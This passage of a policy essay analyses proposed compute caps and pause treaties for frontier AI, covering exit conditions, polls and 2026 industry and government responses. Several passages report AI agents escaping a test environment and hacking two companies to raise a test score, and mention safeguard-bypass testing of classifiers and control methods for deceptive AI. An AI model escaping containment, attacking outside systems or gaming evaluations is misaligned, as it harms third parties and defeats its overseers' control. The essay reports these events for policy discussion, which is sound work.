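The draft also does not restrict the urgent power to cuts, so a Director-General who feared that an outside country was about to overtake the members could argue for raising the cap. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. An unnecessary cut would delay developers by a month, but a model trained during a mistaken increase would still exist afterwards. American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each large run, but it would be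 safer if the urgent power could only be used to lower the cap.

The technical body would at least have good evidence, because it could test any model trained legally under the agreement and would watch for new prompting methods that made old models more capable. Miotti and Wasil's conference would have no tests of its own.

The council could amend the articles themselves by consensus. It would send the proposed text and an explanation to the agreement's other members, who could suggest amendments but not vote. It would also invite them to a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can change quickly. The council could admit more countries, but each would also have a veto.

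Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure. It would make loopholes just as hard to close, and it could keep a limit in place after most experts thought it unnecessary, since a government that was behind in AI might prefer a permanent freeze to a race it expected to lose. MIRI presents the amendment process as an alternative to military action. If a veto blocked an amendment, a government that thought the limit had become dangerous could still withdraw, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips.

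### If nobody agrees

A deadlock has very different effects under different designs. The table shows how much the largest allowed run would grow in effective compute during a three-year deadlock.

| Design | Cap after three years | Effective compute if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Effective compute if efficiency improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap doubles every year | 8 times the start | 216 times | 8,000 times |
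| Cap is fixed | Unchanged | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| Cap automatically falls 3-fold a year | A 27th of the start | Unchanged | 37 times |
| Pause waits for a trigger, and runs grow 5-fold a year | No cap | 3,375 times | 125,000 times |

Under a rising schedule such as Dalrymple's, the limit loosens unless the experts vote to slow it. Larks's yearly increases happen only after a model passes, so the limit stays fixed if the regulator approves nothing.

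A fixed cap also loosens as algorithms become more efficient. A government that wants more capable AI therefore doesn't have to win a vote to raise the cap, because it can veto every cut and wait. This makes the research ban in Scher and colleagues' agreement more important than the amendment rules. If the ban held efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, three years of deadlock would raise effective compute only 1.7-fold.

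A cap that fell automatically would hold capabilities steady without anyone having to agree to each cut, but only if the drafters had correctly guessed how fast efficiency would improve. If efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year while the cap fell to a third of its previous level each year, after three years the cap would allow about 15 per cent of the original effective compute.

Drafters could combine automatic cuts with the council's veto by lowering the cap every year unless both governments agreed to stop the cut. Either government could then insist on the cut. This would suit countries that mainly feared superintelligence, but it would be harder to get others to sign, because either government could also refuse to correct a rate that was too strict.

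### Why a deadlock might not preserve a pause

A pause could become too costly to enforce even if nobody agreed to lift it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that have stopped developing frontier AI, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarted, it would at first need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because the follower gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as the gap closes.

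The leader would have to discover the restart and respond within that time. But companies would keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret restart would go faster the later it began. In Gan's example, companies double their compute every six months, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. Once catching up takes less than about 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than at least one of the countries gains from the pause.

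In the example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It would remain worthwhile for 25.5 months if the two countries also did matched safety research and could verify it, and for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause wouldn't be worthwhile even at the start.

These figures depend on values that Gan assumed for what each country wants, so they aren't predictions of when a real agreement would fail. But a growing stock of chips would shorten the warning time whatever those values were. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could slow that growth by limiting chip production, if both governments agreed. Otherwise, an agreement meant to last decades would depend on monitoring becoming much cheaper.

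### What would count as safe enough

The campaigners and researchers who want a halt disagree about what should end it.

| Proposal | Exit condition | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Compelling evidence that the agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence | The agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of AI, and a cautious global project | The United States and China |
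| PauseAI | Knowledge of how to build more powerful AI safely, with strong democratic control | An international agency would approve training runs, but nobody is named to judge democratic control |

Miotti and Wasil don't define "compelling". The agency would do the research itself, so it would be judging its own work, and it couldn't directly test whether it could build superintelligence safely without building it. The treaty also has no exception to its separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence. If the agency lifted the compute cap, members could train models of any size but would still have to ban the most capable ones.

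Scher and colleagues give their conditions in the paper accompanying the agreement and say the details are open to debate. Experts could test for a record of solved problems in alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) if they listed the problems in advance. But the record would come mostly from models small enough to be legal. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in much more capable systems, so ten years of success with small models would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

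Consensus is easier to measure, by surveying experts, but someone has to choose the experts. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability, and each would give a government reluctant to lift the limit another reason to refuse.

Finke describes how tests of misuse controls can mislead, even though these controls look like the easiest condition to test. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get around a model's safeguards, and nobody found a way to make it answer all ten harmful test questions. In a public challenge open to anyone, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that required only the first test would have relaxed the limit too early.

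PauseAI wants regular international meetings on the progress of safety research, but doesn't specify what the research must show. An inspector could check some parts of democratic control, such as whether an elected body had the power to shut a system down. But PauseAI also wants every UN member to sign the treaty, and the many undemocratic governments among them would be unlikely to accept a definition of democratic control that excluded them.

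### A fixed term with conditions to follow

Past treaties offer little help in writing an exit condition. Finke reviewed nine treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None listed the achievements that would end it. Most set a time limit or explained how a country could leave before the treaty met its goal. New START, for example, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two countries extended it by five years, Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has now expired.

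Finke distinguishes conditions for raising a compute limit from conditions for ending the agreement, and would prefer a series of gradual increases. A good condition should have four properties, which Finke tentatively ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: it is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Sovereignty: it leaves governments a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
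3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

The next table gives Finke's grades for seven approaches.

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
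| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree on conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

No approach gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. Counting incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, which seems generous because Finke doubts that a lack of accidents under the limit shows that AI would be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

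Measuring progress in safety is the most accurate approach, but someone has to judge that progress. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over a set period, such as the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects some governments to reject the answer, either because they are more or less cautious than the council or because they care more about other risks, such as unemployment. The council could instead judge solutions to a list of specific problems, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems. The list might include a mathematical proof that a capable system can't produce harmful output, though many developers consider such proofs out of reach.

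Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If governments couldn't agree on them within five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

Finke's proposal draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries promised to do research before they knew which chemicals to restrict. They agreed on binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Restrictions would come first, and research would help decide when to relax them.

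The plan has the opposite default from Scher and colleagues' agreement: the limit would end unless governments agreed to extend it. A country that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to end. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO countries, more than 30 governments in total, have joined, and suggests letting a smaller group decide if unanimity seems too unlikely.

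Companies that expected the limit to end could also prepare for that date, as Finke acknowledges. At 5-fold yearly growth, the overhang could allow a jump to runs 3,125 times as large after five years. Even a much smaller jump would be dangerous if governments ended the limit because they couldn't agree on what was safe. The plan would be safer if the limit continued until governments agreed on how to relax it, though fewer might sign.

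### Does the agreement need an exit plan now?

Supporters of MIRI's agreement and of Plan A have argued online about how much of this to decide in advance. Plan A at least has a timetable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the delay is meant to give the world time to prepare. As Gan summarises it, the countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Forethought analysed an earlier pause, starting around 2030.

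Critics of MIRI's agreement complained that it had no such path back to development. One defender replied that the governing body it creates could relax the rules once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The defender thought a more specific plan would be artificial, since people will later know more about what safety requires, and doubted that Plan A had a better path back. MIRI does want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, as the last of its six stages.

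A supporter of Plan A answered that once the governing body began approving development, the world would be following something like Plan A anyway. The supporter also thought a major drawback of MIRI's agreement was that it would slow the safety work needed before approvals could begin, since researchers can use more capable models as assistants as well as test subjects. The supporter would accept a safety case based on control, which shows that people can safely get useful work out of an AI even if it is trying to deceive them. Others in the debate thought that an AI good enough to solve the hardest safety problems would already be too dangerous to use.

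Another reader thought the governing body could solve this by giving safety researchers extra compute when independent experts confirmed they needed it. Under the 2025 agreement, though, either the United States or China could veto such an exception.

The two sides also disagree about how long governments can wait. The Plan A supporter mainly worried that the situation could change badly during a 30-year halt, for example if countries suddenly pulled out. The supporter had taken part in war games, in which people play the governments involved, and said that agreements like these often broke down. If a halt is unlikely to last 30 years, it matters a great deal whether safety research speeds up or slows down in the meantime. Someone who expects alignment to take decades whatever researchers do has less reason to care about the speed of research and more reason to make the agreement hard to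 leave.

Nobody can yet write down a reliable test for safe superintelligence, but MIRI could still specify who would assess a safety case, what access they would have to the model and what would happen if the American and Chinese experts disagreed. Under its current proposal, the governing body consists of the two governments, each with a veto, and they might interpret the same safety case differently.

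Another reader asked why a superpower would permanently give up power, and called the withdrawal terms underdeveloped. One of the drafters replied that they had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones they had written. The objection about giving up power applies more strongly to countries outside the council, because under the November draft the United States and China keep a veto over every change.

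## How governments, companies and the public responded

Governments first had the chance to take up a compute cap at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories of Bilge's open letter hoped the summit would start work on a treaty, and Miotti and Wasil wanted Britain or the United States to cap training compute soon afterwards. Governments did neither. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together, write their own policies and meet again, but they set no limit on training.

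The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a conditional pause. Sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But the promise was voluntary, each company chose its own thresholds, and none had to state them in FLOP. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

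No government had adopted a compute cap, fixed or changing over time, by December 2026. Lawmakers used compute thresholds only to trigger duties such as reporting, capability tests and incident monitoring, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes.

### Campaigns without a number

Campaigners have mostly left compute limits out of the statements they ask people to sign. By December 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. In their statement, they warn about superintelligence but don't specify a level of training compute. ControlAI's policy brief proposes requiring a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but parliamentarians could back the campaign without having a view on that threshold.

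PauseAI's written proposal includes a numerical compute limit, but its protesters have also made simpler demands. In May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, they demonstrated in several countries for a pause. In June 2025 they gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of having broken its Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their complaint was about safety reporting, and Google could have resolved it without training a smaller model.

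PauseAI also lists two measures that a country could take without a treaty or compute limit. The country could ban training AI on copyrighted material, and it could make developers liable for crimes that people commit using their models. Both measures would slow development by making it more expensive, but neither would reliably stop a rich company from training a very large model.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton were among the signatories. The statement is a conditional pause without a compute limit, so people who disagree about whether to set the limit at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP could easily sign it. A government that wanted to enforce the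 ban would still have to decide which training runs to stop.

### What the polls asked

Polls have repeatedly found that most Americans want slower AI development, but the questions rarely mention compute. In April 2023, YouGov's own poll asked more than 20,000 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 per cent were in favour. In July, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, paid YouGov to survey about 1,000 American voters. Seventy-two per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up.

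PauseAI puts American support for a pause at 64 to 69 per cent. The top figure matches the 69 per cent support for a six-month pause. That is weak evidence of support for PauseAI's own proposal, a pause above 10^25 FLOP that might never end.

Organisations that were not campaigning on the issue have since asked similar questions. A Fox News poll, reported by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked voters to choose between care and speed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) both asked about the pace of progress, as did AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) give that survey's figures in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

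| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Over 20,000 US adults | A six-month pause on some AI development | 69% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | About 1,000 US voters | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | US registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
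| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

YouGov got almost the same figure in May 2026 without the advocates' involvement, so their poll doesn't look like an outlier. In a later YouGov poll, from the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

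It is much less clear what these people want the government to do. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a compute cap or help for workers who lose their jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A cap at 10^24 FLOP might do little for him, because most of the proposals don't restrict narrow AI.

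The polls are more useful as evidence on the argument about competition with China. Most voters in the Fox News poll chose caution over staying ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, while a much larger share said the same of human control. But Balara also reports little agreement on who should regulate AI, so people who want caution might still oppose an international agency, or a council on which China has a veto.

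### A letter from inside the companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so society had time to prepare.

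A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development.

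The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to pace AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and strongly supports the request. The letter sets no limit or conditions for starting or ending a slowdown, and it doesn't name any of the earlier treaties. But it asks for largely the same tools that those treaties depend on. Scher and colleagues specified a cap in 2025, but admitted that some of the technology for verifying it was years away.

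The employees also argue, much as Miotti and Wasil did in 2023, that companies don't slow down by themselves because each company and country is under competitive pressure to keep going. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. A limit that binds everyone removes that reason, as long as each can verify that the others are complying. In August the AI Futures Project responded to the letter with the four pacing options described earlier.

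On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They had led the work on what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. They asked AI companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

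The statement by Bores and colleagues proposes a conditional pace for AI development, with an exit condition but no numerical compute limit. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they asked companies to do it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They say the framework shouldn't replace laws. However, companies could write an agreement that suited them, and Bores and colleagues don't say what would happen to a company that refused to join or later broke the agreement.

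### From letter to presidential accord

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in mid-September and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents did things nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

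Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He noted that the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. The state legislators' framework has the same problem, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

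Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but the media scholar Dave Karpf was more critical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the basis of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf thought people should take Amodei's warnings seriously and, for that reason, stop giving him so much power.

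President Trump largely left AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and six of them signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

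The accord therefore does almost the opposite of a compute cap. A cap would limit how far companies could develop AI but let them decide how to work below that limit, while the accord addresses how they manage themselves and sets no limit on development. Amodei still welcomed part of the accord because it also recommends steps similar to his outside evaluators.

Trump's policy towards China was similarly mixed. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A hotline resembles the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, in which the two countries share information before they limit anything, but the process could stop there without American interest in going further.

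Other governments made broader promises. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but did not agree on common risk limits. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Miotti and Wasil had also allowed a year for a treaty, but their treaty was already drafted and included a cap.

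### Sixty to ninety days

Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and government power to block dangerous models. The speed limit comes closest to a compute limit that changes over time. A company that built a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

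The wait restricts how companies use a model, so they could still train one of any size. As in the nine-month version that the AI Futures Project had suggested in August, the cutoff moves forward automatically, so nobody has to estimate how fast training efficiency is improving. But the permitted model improves as fast as the frontier does. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the historical rate, a model from 90 days ago has about half the effective compute of the newest one, and a model from 60 days ago has nearly two-thirds. The nine-month version would limit researchers to a model with about an eighth.

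In practice, new models arrive in jumps, and a lot depends on what counts as "much more capable". A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was large enough to start the clock.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the proposal would delay AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay is about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all office work. Those figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He welcomed the idea but wanted a longer delay.

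Acting on its own, Anthropic also decided to try a 14-day wait and postponed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement would have less effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A cap on training runs alone has the same weakness, which supports Scher and colleagues' decision to add a research ban to their cap.

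The reaction was cooler than in September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. The charge has some force for the testing and assessment rules, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than a new company can. It fits the waiting period less well, because a company with a very capable model loses the most from not being able to use it for research, and Anthropic has some of the best models. The charge would fit a compute cap even less well, since the leading companies are the ones that train above it.

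Amodei also argued against some legal protections that a company might want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed with both points but was more critical of Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its safety standards. He thinks this encourages other companies to race to superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

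### Limiting compute or judging danger

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what the government should measure. Amodei would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports that power, but prefers to limit the compute that companies use for capability research.

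His colleague Westover (2026) explains the preference in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the approach he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before using it, and must stop development if it fails. Westover doubts that anyone currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under great pressure to let companies continue. Companies might then carry on much as before, but with official approval.

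Westover also thinks this approach covers too few sources of danger. Thieves could steal a company's research methods and use them to build something harmful, even if the company never released a dangerous model. Like MIRI, he compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early because the brakes may not work as well as expected.

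A compute limit avoids most of these judgements, but it restricts safe and dangerous uses of compute alike. Companies that train small, harmless models lose as much as other companies. This is a strong reason to prefer safety cases once auditors know how to assess them, but a weaker one until then.

The waiting period falls somewhere in between, since it requires a judgement about capability but not about safety. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), finds a limit on research compute about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. The limit slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more lasting effects. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever was more feasible. The waiting period may be easier to pass, since the head of a leading company supports it.

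The AI Futures Project is also the clearest link between the 2026 debate and the earlier treaties. Lifland names MIRI's 2025 agreement, which he calls Plan S, as one of two international deals worth negotiating. Larsen and Dean suggest using the year their compute limit would gain to put Plan S or Plan A in place. Amodei's September essay instead discusses the 2023 pause letter, mainly to explain why he thought it was wrong.

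### Would the time be useful?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them for safety with learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

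Supporters of a cap in 2023 could reply that governments could also have used the time to negotiate a treaty and develop ways to check on chips, neither of which requires an advanced model. Three years later, the employees complained in their letter that the world still lacked those tools. But Amodei's point does count against keeping a strict cap for a long time, since researchers would learn little about models that nobody could build. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting people keep existing models, which are now far more informative than those of 2023.

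Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, and expects it to take many years. If he is right, a short slowdown mainly helps by giving governments time to arrange a longer one.

### China, cures and control

Trump's main objection to slowing down AI development is that China would gain an advantage. Amodei shares part of this worry and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he would protect that lead by supporting three bills in Congress, including one on chip security.

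Parrack thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. An American advantage of nine to one in compute would therefore become more valuable over time. Parrack says this could fail if China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working.

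This argument supports a modest slowdown better than it supports a treaty. Under a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, nine times as many chips wouldn't let anyone train a larger model, though they would still help run existing ones. Lifland's answer is closer to MIRI's. The American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

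Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Under the proposed treaties, people could keep using specialised medical AI, and MIRI's version would also let them use existing general models. This meets his concern if those systems can find most of the cures. If the cures depend on much more capable general models, a long pause would lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and its supporters have to argue that the risk of extinction justifies this.

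Karpf's question about who should have the power to set the pace of AI development applies to governments as well as companies. MIRI proposes narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries, starting with only two. Amodei would instead require a defined administrative process before the government could block a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects the decisions to be contentious even so, but would rather leave them to the government than to companies with a stake in the result.

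Objections about enforcement remain the hardest to answer in general terms, because enforcement depends on the specific rule. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing before long, perhaps after more accidents or once policymakers understand how fast AI is improving itself. He warns that they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out the details by then. He wants bill text and technical detail because, until there is a definite proposal, opponents can attack supporters for things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no real policy would bring. The treaties proposed in 2023 and 2025 provide a good deal of both, but they would set an international cap, which the American president has shown no interest in negotiating.
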